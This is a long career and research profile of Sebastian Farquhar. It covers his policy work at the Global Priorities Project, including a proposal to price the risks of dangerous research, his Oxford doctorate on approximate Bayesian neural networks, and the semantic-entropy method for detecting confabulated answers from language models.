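# Sebastian Farquhar: career and research, from the Global Priorities Project to Oxford and Google DeepMind

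## Early career: effective altruism and policy on catastrophic risk, to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar is a machine-learning researcher who joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022 to work on the safety of advanced AI. Before that came a doctorate at Oxford on uncertainty in neural networks, and before the doctorate several years of policy work on pandemics and other catastrophes. In outline:

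- From about 2012: founding team of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good
- Before 2015: management consultant at McKinsey & Company
- From January 2015: director and project manager of the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group in Oxford, with related posts at its two parent organisations
- 2017 to 2022: doctorate in computer science at Oxford (the university's own page has a leaving date of 14 February 2023)
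- 2021 to 2025: research fellowship at Oxford
- From 2022: alignment research at Google DeepMind

A few terms recur throughout Farquhar's career. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks.

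### From physics and philosophy to policy

Farquhar took a master's degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford. According to *Sebastian Farquhar*, a University of Oxford profile from the doctoral years, Farquhar worked on start-ups in the effective altruism community from 2012. *Seb Farquhar*, an undated official biography on the movement's website, says Farquhar also worked at 80,000 Hours and then at McKinsey, where the work was mostly for the public and social sectors. The biography also contains two claims that need checking.

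According to the biography, Farquhar wrote "the world's first ever statement of what effective altruism was". The biography gives no title, date or place of publication for this statement, so readers cannot compare it with rival candidates. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, Farquhar later recalled some favourite suggestions for naming the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Oxford charity that housed 80,000 Hours and several sister projects. One was the "Federation for Effective Altruism Research", whose initials spell FEAR. Someone who remembers the jokes from the naming was probably around early enough to have written a first definition, but this circumstantial evidence only makes the claim plausible.

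The other claim, that Farquhar joined the Centre "to establish the Global Priorities Project", is wrong if "establish" means "found", because the project already existed. In the comments under *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations*, a fundraising appeal from shortly before Farquhar's arrival, a colleague reported that the project had hired Farquhar from McKinsey as "director and project manager", to start in January. Another commenter mentioned that it already had one dedicated employee, at three-quarters time. In the same discussion, Farquhar described a group that had been trying several routes to influence. The claim may only mean that Farquhar turned a part-time effort into an organisation. By March 2015 Farquhar and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt were both working on it more or less full time, and three others were each putting in a couple of hours a week.

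The Global Priorities Project belonged jointly to the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied existential risks. The biography also lists Farquhar as a "Project Manager" at the institute, responsible for external relations. By the end of 2015, Farquhar was answering donors' questions about the whole Centre's budget and drawing a salary from the part of the Centre that served all its projects.

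### What the Global Priorities Project did

The project studied how to prioritise problems from very different fields by asking which most deserve additional money or time. Farquhar initially guessed that a small group could do more by building tools for policy-makers than by advising fellow effective altruists. The project planned to try several models for about six months in 2015 and then keep the best. It could have become a think tank, a consultancy that evaluates policies, or the start of a new academic discipline.

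Farquhar said in March 2015 that officials are well-meaning and very busy, so the project should find out what they are struggling with, write something short they can use, and get paper copies into their offices. It had done this with the UK's National Risk Assessment. A contact in central government had also asked for a plain guide to discount rates, the rates at which governments mark down future costs and benefits. Farquhar recognized that with such a broad remit, the project could build only a few strong relationships in each field, so it planned to give its specific proposals to specialist groups to promote.

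The Global Priorities Project's largest claimed success was in British aid. It had advocated, among other policies, more spending on research into pandemic prevention and into treatments and vaccines for malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases, and the UK government raised that budget by £2.5 billion over five years. That winter a donor asked whether the Centre did more good than the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. In response, Farquhar cited the aid decision as a lower bound on the project's achievements. If the project's calculations were right, the increase was worth between $1.5 billion and $30 billion in donations to the foundation, so even a very small share of the credit would justify the project's budget.

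A forum user challenged that share. Farquhar immediately agreed that the change was "absolutely not a thing that just GPP did". The economist Angus Deaton and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, had publicly recommended much the same, and about half a dozen others had made narrower suggestions. Farquhar guessed, with about 75% confidence, that between 5 and 50 causally connected groups had made a recommendation, in either direction, on the balance between research and direct work in global health. To judge its own part, the project asked the officials it had advised how much the advice had mattered, but most preferred that it not share their answers.

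If the lowest valuation is split equally among fifty groups, the project's share is $30 million, against a budget of roughly £220,000 for 2016 (about $330,000 at the time). But the project's impact depends on the chance that the government would have decided differently without it, which an equal split doesn't measure. In a crowded field that chance may be tiny, though on the lowest valuation it has to exceed only about 1 in 4,500 for a year's budget to beat bed nets. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether it did, because the valuation was the project's own and the evidence about influence stayed in private conversations.

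The Global Priorities Project did not stay independent for long. In July 2016, *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2016) announced that the Centre would merge four of its five teams, including the project, under a single management. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, became chief executive, and Farquhar was to "continue to work on policy", in practice with the philosopher Toby Ord. The Centre's *Fundraising for 2017* lists the project under mistakes because it had been "insufficiently focused". The same document credits the policy work with advice to Britain's aid department on choosing cost-effective projects, and to Parliament and the White House science office on the long-term implications of AI.

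### Putting a price on dangerous research

The most developed idea of these years came out of a dispute over influenza research. In 2012 several research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals through the air. Biologists call such work "gain-of-function" research because it gives an organism a new ability. Supporters expected it to lead to better surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that a strain might escape from a laboratory or that somebody would follow the published method to make one. The US government paused its funding for the most worrying experiments and commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

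Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way around this mismatch in a 2016 working paper, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*. In the journal version, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argued that there is no need to measure the benefits of research if someone measures its risks.

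Their argument starts from the difference between not knowing how likely a scenario is and not knowing what the scenarios are. A laboratory accident causes a pandemic only through a chain of events, such as a worker catching the virus, passing it on outside, and the outbreak escaping control. An analyst can estimate the likelihood of each link from accident records and models of how disease spreads. The estimates will be poor, since the records are patchy and nobody can test how well a new virus would spread among people. The possible benefits can't be listed in this way, because scientists run experiments to find out things they do not know. When researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, critics complained about vague promises of future usefulness. The researchers later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic, which no one could have predicted in the grant application.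 Deliberate misuse falls somewhere between accidents and benefits, since attackers' aims and skills are hard to guess, but insurers do sell cover against terrorism.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that even a very bad number is better than none, because people can debate an explicit estimate openly, whereas an implicit one hides the usual human errors about small probabilities.

Most of a grant committee's job is already to compare projects with vague benefits, but committees leave out the danger to the public. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Under the proposal, an independent assessor would calculate a project's expected harm by multiplying the probability of each kind of accident by the damage it would do, then adding up the results. That sum would go into the project's budget like any other cost, and the committee would compare projects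 as it does now.

An invented example shows how this would go. A laboratory wants $500,000 a year to study a flu virus. Assessors put the chance that the work starts a pandemic at one in a million per year, and the damage from such a pandemic at $1 trillion. The expected harm is then

0.000001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1,000,000 a year,

and the committee sees a project that costs $1.5 million a year. It may still say yes, if the science looks good enough to justify three times the original price. A redesigned experiment with a weakened strain and a tenth of the risk would cost $600,000, so the laboratory has a reason to redesign. The example also exposes the soft spot in the scheme. If competent assessors disagree about the probability by a factor of ten either way, the surcharge could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million, and the choice of assessor may matter more than the science.

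Farquhar and colleagues did not want the charge to shrink research overall, so they suggested that governments raise science budgets to compensate. In their view, the public already pays, but later and without having agreed to it. They cited the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, caused by poorly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments bore the cost of slaughtering the animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

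### Insurance or a central assessor

Under compulsory insurance, insurers would set the price of the risk. The law would make a laboratory liable for the damage its accidents cause, whether or not it was negligent, and require it to buy cover. Liability alone would not be enough, because a university can lose no more than it owns, so damage beyond that point gives it no further reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". An insurer has its own money at stake, which gives it a strong reason to estimate the risk accurately and charge careful laboratories less.

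The alternative is a central assessment, in which a body commissioned by the state would estimate the risk of each type of research, convert the expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life (the figure officials use when they weigh safety spending against lives saved), and collect the charge. This would also cover misuse, because an assessor can charge for the risk in advance, while a court could hardly trace a terrorist attack back to one published paper. That is a considerable advantage, since Gryphon Scientific had judged the risks from misuse to be at least as large as those from accidents.

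No insurer could pay for a pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues propose an explicit cap on liability, as the United States has had for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They expect that a large enough cap would still make laboratories more careful, but the invented example suggests otherwise for the worst cases. With liability capped at $10 billion, about the size of the American nuclear industry's shared pool, the expected payout on a one-in-a-million pandemic falls from $1 million a year to $10,000. The surcharge then gives laboratories 99% less incentive to prevent the kind of disaster that prompted the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues say that a capped scheme would need regulators to manage the most extreme risks. That seems right, and it means insurance would be most useful for moderate accidents.

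A central charge has no such ceiling, but it is open to political influence. An assessor who loses nothing by being wrong might set the charge too high for research that is unpopular for other reasons, or too low for established institutions. Farquhar and his co-authors acknowledge that interested parties would press the assessor, and that the estimates involve so much guesswork that this pressure could work. They reply that existing oversight has the same weakness, and that anyone worried about it can choose insurance instead, since an insurer's profit motive counteracts political pressure. This reply is fair but incomplete, because legislators would still decide which damages count.

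Dangerous work might also move to countries that do not charge for it. Farquhar and colleagues think many researchers would rather stay at the top laboratories, and suggest that leading journals could demand proof of insurance before they publish. Journals seem unlikely to enforce such a rule well, though, since the same article cites a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none of which reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

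If a near miss raises the premium, laboratories will stop reporting near misses. The paper proposes forbidding such increases or having the central assessor ignore recent accidents. Either rule protects reporting, but it also means that the price a laboratory pays won't reflect some of the best evidence about its safety.

In the working paper Cotton-Barratt and colleagues declined to choose between insurance and central assessment, and the journal article leaves the choice open too.

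### The report for Finland's foreign ministry

While the pricing paper was on its way to publication, Farquhar, his two co-authors and three colleagues were writing a much broader report for the Global Priorities Project, funded by Finland's foreign ministry. *Existential Risk* (2017) told diplomats what the international community could do about threats to humanity as a whole. Farquhar is listed as lead author in the University of Oxford's announcement of the report's launch at the Finnish embassy in London, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*.

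The case for reducing extinction risk is partly economic and partly ethical. A country that reduces the risk bears the whole cost but receives only a small share of the benefit, so each country waits for others to act. Most of the benefit goes to people not yet born, who have no vote. The ethical argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing. The Global Priorities Project adds that Parfit seems to assume the surviving 1% could rebuild, which may be false, and that reasonable people resist his conclusion on other grounds.

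For a report of this kind the method was unusually explicit. More than 50 researchers and policy-makers helped, through three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki. The first, in February 2016, produced over 140 possible objectives by the Future of Humanity Institute's count; the report's own tally of proposals starts at 107. Team members scored the proposals separately, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already going into them. They kept the top 15 and added two from categories that had otherwise dropped out. Closer study cut the 17 to six, and then to three recommendations:

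- develop governance for research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space;
- plan and rehearse, at international level, for severe pandemics of engineered pathogens;
- build international attention to existential risk, for instance through UN declarations, training courses for diplomats or a dedicated UN office.

Liability insurance for gain-of-function research was among the 17. The team called it a "plausible idea" but dropped it because it concerned one scientific community more than diplomats. The team also noted that the American advisory process on the subject had already closed.

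The engineered-pandemic recommendation is the most concrete of the three. International exercises at the time mostly rehearsed natural outbreaks or attacks with known diseases such as plague and smallpox. The recommendation had a precedent in a smallpox exercise that exposed poor preparation and helped persuade the US government to buy vaccine for every citizen. The call for more attention is vaguer and harder to judge. Proposals of that type had also done well at the first workshop, though the Future of Humanity Institute acknowledged that this might reflect who attended. A short passage on AI, included among the risks, cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, but none of the three recommendations deals specifically with AI.

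### Counting the money in AI safety

Farquhar did turn to AI that same month, with a survey of who was paying for research on its dangers. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is a guest post dated 20 February, and the title also appears among Farquhar's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey's totals for spending on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines were:

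| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

In 2014 almost all of this work happened at two places, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme. Google DeepMind's technical safety group, probably the second-largest in the world, then had three to four full-time researchers.

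Farquhar acknowledged that his figures were rough. They cover only people who regarded themselves as working on AI safety, which leaves out mainstream computer scientists who made software more reliable for other reasons. He estimated company spending by guessing how much time individual researchers gave to safety and multiplying that by about $300,000 each. A researcher who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI could therefore count for about ten times as much as before while doing the same work. Several key people moved to companies in 2016, so the doubling in spending that year overstates the growth in research, though the rise in the number of organisations suggests that much of the growth was real. Open Philanthropy, a single foundation, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, seven times Farquhar's estimate for the entire field in 2016.

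Farquhar also found that funding for strategy and policy work was growing more slowly than funding for technical work, and suggested a master's or doctoral programme to train people in strategy and policy. In 2017 Farquhar moved into technical work by starting a doctorate at Oxford, but did not leave policy immediately. With many others, Farquhar co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm.

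## The Oxford doctorate: judging approximate reasoning in neural networks, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 Farquhar joined Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), Yarin Gal's research group. Gal supervised Farquhar's doctorate at Oxford's Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security, and a University of Oxford profile describes the work as "safe and secure machine learning". According to the university, one of the first projects, in 2018, looked for a way that a hospital could delete old patient records, as privacy rules may require, without its neural network forgetting what it had learned from them. Farquhar worked on this project with Gal. Most of the doctorate went into the more basic question of how to tell whether a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is any good.

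### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network calculates an output, such as a diagnosis, from an input, such as a photograph, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training an ordinary network settles on one value for each weight, even though other values might have fitted the same data equally well and led to a different diagnosis. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Its prediction is confident if most of the plausible weights lead to the same answer, and uncertain otherwise.

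The distribution comes from Bayes' theorem. The prior, p(θ), is the probability of a setting θ of all the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is how probable the data D would be if that setting were right. Together they give the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data have come in:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

A simple example is a model with a single weight that must be either 1 or 2, each with a prior probability of one half. If the data are three times as probable under 2 as under 1, the posterior probabilities are 25% for 1 and 75% for 2. The model's prediction is then the average of the predictions under the two values, weighted by those probabilities.

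p(D) is hard to compute because it adds up likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. The toy model has two settings. A network with 1,000 weights, each limited to ten values, would have 10 to the power of 1,000 settings, and real networks have millions of weights that vary continuously. Nobody can therefore compute the exact posterior of a large network, and predictions need a sum of the same size.

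Researchers approximate it instead. In variational inference, they choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior, rewarding fit to the data and penalising distance from the prior. The usual choice is the mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method, moves through the space of possible weights and collects samples from the posterior itself. It is the best available check on the faster methods, although nobody can be sure how many steps are enough.

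### The argument of the thesis

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) begins with the classical reasons for being Bayesian. Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes showed that any system of reasoning that meets a few requirements of consistency must follow the laws of probability. One such requirement is that two routes from the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue that only beliefs that obey these laws are safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. For example, suppose someone gives both rain and no rain tomorrow a 60% chance, and will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather.

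Under both arguments, a reasoner is either rational or irrational. Every practical method for neural networks is approximate, so they all count as irrational, and the arguments give no reason to prefer one to another.

Farquhar considers two ways to rescue it. The first is to rank methods by how close they come to the true posterior, but different measures of closeness give different rankings. If the posterior has two separate peaks, one common measure favours an approximation that fits a single peak well, and another favours one that stretches over both. The second is to count how much money a reasoner would lose to a Dutch book. That amount depends on which bets come up and what they are worth, so it already depends on the data and stakes of a particular problem.

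Farquhar therefore concludes that approximations have to be compared for particular decisions, by which method leads to better results on average given the kind of data and how serious each kind of error is.

For a hospital, deciding how heavily to weigh each kind of error is less arbitrary than choosing a measure of distance, because missing a diseased eye has real consequences, while nothing about the hospital's work favours one distance over another. The loss of generality is a more serious problem than arbitrariness. Farquhar concedes that a method may do well on one dataset and badly on the next, and that this approach can never show with complete confidence that one approximation is better than another. He partly addresses this by choosing tasks that depend on something characteristically Bayesian, such as updating beliefs step by step.

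In one such task, a network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on through five pairs, losing access to the old images each time. Exact Bayesian inference would preserve what was learned from earlier pairs, because the posterior from one pair serves as the prior for the next. An established method, variational continual learning, had done well in easier versions of the test, where the network was told which two digits to choose between or could keep 40 old images from each stage. When Farquhar removed both kinds of help, the network got only the latest pair right, so its accuracy fell from about 100% to 50%, then 33%, and so on. So the approximate posterior was failing to preserve earlier learning, which was the reason for using it, and the standard tests had hidden the failure.

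### Depth as a substitute for correlation

The thesis also defends the mean-field approximation, which many researchers considered too crude. For 1,000 weights, it needs 1,000 variances, while a full covariance matrix, which also records how each pair of weights varies together, has 500,500 distinct entries. In 1992 David MacKay, an early and influential writer on Bayesian neural networks, called the simpler version "no good" because the weights in the true posterior are strongly correlated. Researchers later put much work into richer approximations, but even efficient ones could take more than twice as long to train.

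Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, reply that users care about the distribution of a network's predictions, and that a deep network can produce complicated predictions from simple, independent weights. A very small network without any non-linear steps shows how. Its first layer multiplies two inputs by weights a1 and a2 and adds the results, and its second layer multiplies the sum by b. The output is the same as that of a single layer with weights

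W1 = b·a1 and W2 = b·a2.

Let a1, a2 and b be independent, with b of variance 1 and with a1 and a2 of mean 2 and 3. Whenever b is high, W1 and W2 both tend to be high, and their covariance is

Var(b) × 2 × 3 = 6.

In a single layer of independent weights, the covariance between any two different weights is zero. With two layers, only entries in the same row or column of the combined weight matrix can be correlated, while with three layers, any two entries can be.

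Depth does not necessarily let independent weights imitate every pattern of correlation. Three layers of 32 by 32 independent weights have 6,144 adjustable numbers, against 525,824 for one fully correlated layer of that size. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that three such layers can exactly reproduce one widely used family of correlated approximations in networks without non-linear steps. They extend part of the argument to real networks, many of which behave linearly within a small region around any given input.

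They also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) can match almost any distribution of predictions. But variational inference may never find the right weights, because the proof relies on very wide layers and very small variances, and such a solution can score badly on the training objective. The theorem is therefore a weak guide to how very wide networks behave in practice.

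The experiments are more directly relevant to practice. In networks of about 1,000 weights, Farquhar and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample around one peak of the posterior, then measured how much accuracy they lost by ignoring correlations between weights. The loss was large with one hidden layer and shrank quickly as they added more. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, full covariance did better with one hidden layer, but mean-field caught up with two or more. Training was so unstable that they kept only the best 10 of 100 runs for each method.

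For large networks, Farquhar and colleagues relied mostly on other groups' results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With one pair of methods and a 152-layer network, the version without correlations classified 80.0% of images correctly and the version with some correlations 79.1%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.057 without correlations and 0.028 with them. They call such differences marginal. That is fair for accuracy, but doubling the error in confidence matters a good deal in a method meant to measure uncertainty. A comparison of two different methods on a smaller network favoured the one without correlations on both measures, so the evidence from large networks is mixed.

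A group mostly at Cambridge reached a more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied the gap between two clusters of data, where a good model should be less certain. They proved that for a mean-field network with one hidden layer, along certain lines, the variance of the output between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. If the variance is 0.01 at each end, it is at most 0.02 in the middle, however wide the gap. Exact inference has no such limit. They also proved that some mean-field networks with two hidden layers have suitable means and variances, but when they trained deeper networks with variational inference, similar overconfidence often remained.

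Neither group disputes the other's theorems. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the Cambridge experiments used at most 16 input dimensions and, in the largest case, 55 training examples, and that the proven limit is very loose for inputs such as images. In ten dimensions it allows the variance in the gap to be 1,024 times the average at the surrounding points. They also trained a three-layer network that became less certain in the gap, though less so than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This single run shows that such networks exist, but not that training usually produces them. For small regression problems, where the output is a number rather than a category, the Cambridge warning still holds, and Farquhar and his co-authors agree that mean-field does poorly there.

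By the time of the thesis, other researchers had published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from much larger networks. Farquhar found few correlations in a network that classified film reviews, but noticeably more in the middle and later layers of an image network. He took this to suggest that the right approximation depends on the architecture, a more modest claim than the one in 2020.

### Radial Bayesian networks

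Mean-field networks often train badly, even if the mean-field approximation is expressive enough. Farquhar, Michael Osborne and Gal blamed how Gaussian distributions behave in many dimensions.

If a point's 10,000 coordinates are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the point's squared distance from the centre is about 10,000 and its distance about 100. Almost every sample lies in a thin shell at that distance, which Farquhar calls a "soap bubble", even though the density is highest at the centre. Two samples are typically about 141 apart.

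Variational inference estimates the direction of each training step from a few sampled settings of the weights. When these samples differ widely, the estimates are noisy. Farquhar traced the effects of this noise in one training run. After about 150 rounds, the noise rose sharply in the part of the objective that measures fit to the data. The optimiser then began to improve the other part, closeness to the prior, at the expense of fit, and accuracy fell even on the training images.

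The remedy is a small change to the sampling. A radial network takes the same Gaussian noise, divides it by its length to leave only a direction, and multiplies the result by a single random number from a standard Gaussian. The distance from the centre is then usually near 1, whether a layer has ten weights or 10,000. (In practice each weight also has its own scale, which training adjusts.) This takes almost no extra computation. The radial distribution is not guaranteed to be closer to the true posterior, but it is easier to train, which fits the thesis's argument against judging approximations only by how close they are to the true posterior.

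The main test was on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The networks sorted photographs of the retina into those that needed medical attention and those that did not. A network's score was the probability that it ranked a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. In a second version of the test, the 30% of images with the least certain predictions went to human experts and the networks were scored on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, this should raise the score.

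| Method | Weights | All images | After referring 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean-field | 15 million | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Mean-field with ad hoc adjustments | 15 million | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Dropout (random parts of the network switched off) | 15 million | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| Radial | 15 million | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Three ordinary networks combined | 45 million | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Three radial networks combined | 45 million | 94.5% | 98.1% |

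The radial network beat plain mean-field by 31 points, but few practitioners would use mean-field without adjusting it, for example by starting with tiny variances or reducing the prior's influence. The radial network beat the adjusted version by only 0.4 points. The radial method was also less sensitive to training settings. In a smaller trial with randomly chosen settings, 44% of radial runs reached good scores, compared with 11% of mean-field runs.

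In a later comparison, published in 2021 by Zachary Nado and many co-authors, including Farquhar, radial networks did worse than adjusted mean-field. Farquhar suggests that the comparison's different architecture may reduce the soap-bubble problem, and that other teams had spent far longer tuning the adjustments. He also allows that his own experiments may have been biased towards the method, because "I wanted my method to perform better". Radial networks seem to address a real training problem with little extra computation, and to help more in some cases than in others.

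Farquhar also worked with Gal and Tom Rainforth on active learning, in which an algorithm picks examples for people to label next. Because it picks unusual examples, the training data no longer represent the population. The three researchers devised weights that correct this bias. The correction helped simple linear models but slightly harmed neural networks, in which the bias had been offsetting a tendency to fit the training data too closely.

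### Second thoughts in January 2022

Near the end of Farquhar's doctorate, another doctoral student wrote on the effective altruism movement's forum that they had gone into Bayesian machine learning to help with AI safety and now doubted that it was relevant. The student had hoped that such a general framework might scale to something like AGI, and that a system that could measure its own uncertainty would be easier to align. But Bayesian methods took a lot of computation for large networks and were years behind the state of the art, and measuring a misaligned system's uncertainty does not align it.

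Farquhar replied on 11 January 2022 that he had begun his own doctorate "with exactly the same reasoning" and shared the doubts. He agreed that existing approximations had big flaws. He still thought the field was worth studying, because probability describes the correct way to learn from evidence and many of the ways AGI could go wrong involve dangerous mistakes in generalising.

He also warned against reading too much into the success of language models. In January 2022 he suspected that AGI would not come from "just doing more of what we are doing now", though he was uncertain and said that people he respected disagreed.

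Farquhar took an analogy from his doctorate into safety research. He thought exact alignment was impossible in much the way that exact Bayesian inference generally is, and he was studying when approximate inference is well defined to learn how alignment might be defined and approximated. The comparison is useful but makes alignment look easier than it is. Bayes' theorem specifies the exact posterior, even if nobody can compute it, and researchers still disagree about how to measure closeness to it. Alignment also lacks an agreed formula for the target.

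## The Oxford research fellowship and the detection of invented answers, 2021 to 2025

Christ Church, an Oxford college, elected Farquhar to a Junior Research Fellowship in computer science in September 2021, according to OATML's *News*. An older University of Oxford profile describes the fellowship as "an independent career-development research post". Farquhar took it up while finishing the doctorate, and supervised students jointly with Gal. From 2022 Farquhar combined the Oxford work with the job at Google DeepMind.

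The dates of Farquhar's other Oxford title are less clear. A later University of Oxford profile lists him as "Associate Member (Senior Research Fellow)" of OATML from 2017 to 2025, but also says that he "continues to work with OATML". The collaboration may have outlasted the title, or the text may be out of date. The range probably covers all his time in the group, since he was a new doctoral student in 2017 and couldn't have held a senior post then.

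Farquhar's best-known work from these years is a method for detecting when a language model is making up its answer. It grew out of the Bayesian research on uncertainty, but it works on a single ordinary model, without a distribution over weights.

### Uncertainty about meaning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A standard measure of uncertainty is then the entropy,

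H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. It is zero if one answer is certain, and highest if many answers are equally likely.

This measure treats every new wording as a new answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, just as it would be if the second answer were "Rome". Adding the two Paris answers together leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and his co-authors call this second figure the semantic entropy. To compute it:

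1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers that entail each other, which means that, given the question, each must be true if the other is.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group.
4. Compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.

Some companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. In that case p can simply be the share of the sampled answers that fall in a group. Suppose a model gives ten answers, all worded differently. Counted as strings, each has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten mean the same, there is one group with p = 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. If they split 7, 2 and 1 among three meanings, it is

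−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Above some chosen threshold, a system could refuse to answer, warn the user or look the matter up.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this on four open models from the OPT family, the largest with 30 billion weights. They scored it much as Farquhar had scored the retina networks, by how often a random correct answer looks more certain than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the different meanings among ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on trivia the probabilities added little to grouping the answers by meaning.

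OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post on the follow-up paper, reports that "subtle bugs" had made the first results much worse than they should have been. The researchers also replaced their formula for estimating the entropy. The version printed in 2023 averaged −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size. In the example above, that would give 1.42 instead of 0.80, because the one stray answer counts as much as the seven that agree.

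### The Nature experiments

By 2024 people were using "hallucination" for almost any false output from a language model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect one kind, which they called confabulation, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* that June. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, so asking again may produce a different one. In their example, a model that was asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

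The main experiments used six open models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. Each answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary-school arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy, and one more with very little randomness, which they treated as the model's actual answer. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers shared a meaning and GPT-4 to mark the actual answer right or wrong, and checked both against human judgments.

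| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Groups ten answers by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own answers and some marked examples, then asks whether its best answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Uses the probabilities of ten answers without grouping them | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Trains a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether it will be right | 0.687 |

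A score of 0.790 means a correct answer looked more certain than a wrong one in about four pairs out of five. The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested it might become more competitive for very capable, honest models on subjects they understand well.

They concluded that confabulation was a principal kind of error in these models, because a trained classifier, which can in principle detect other kinds too, still did worse. But this inference depends on having a good classifier, and theirs was deliberately simple.

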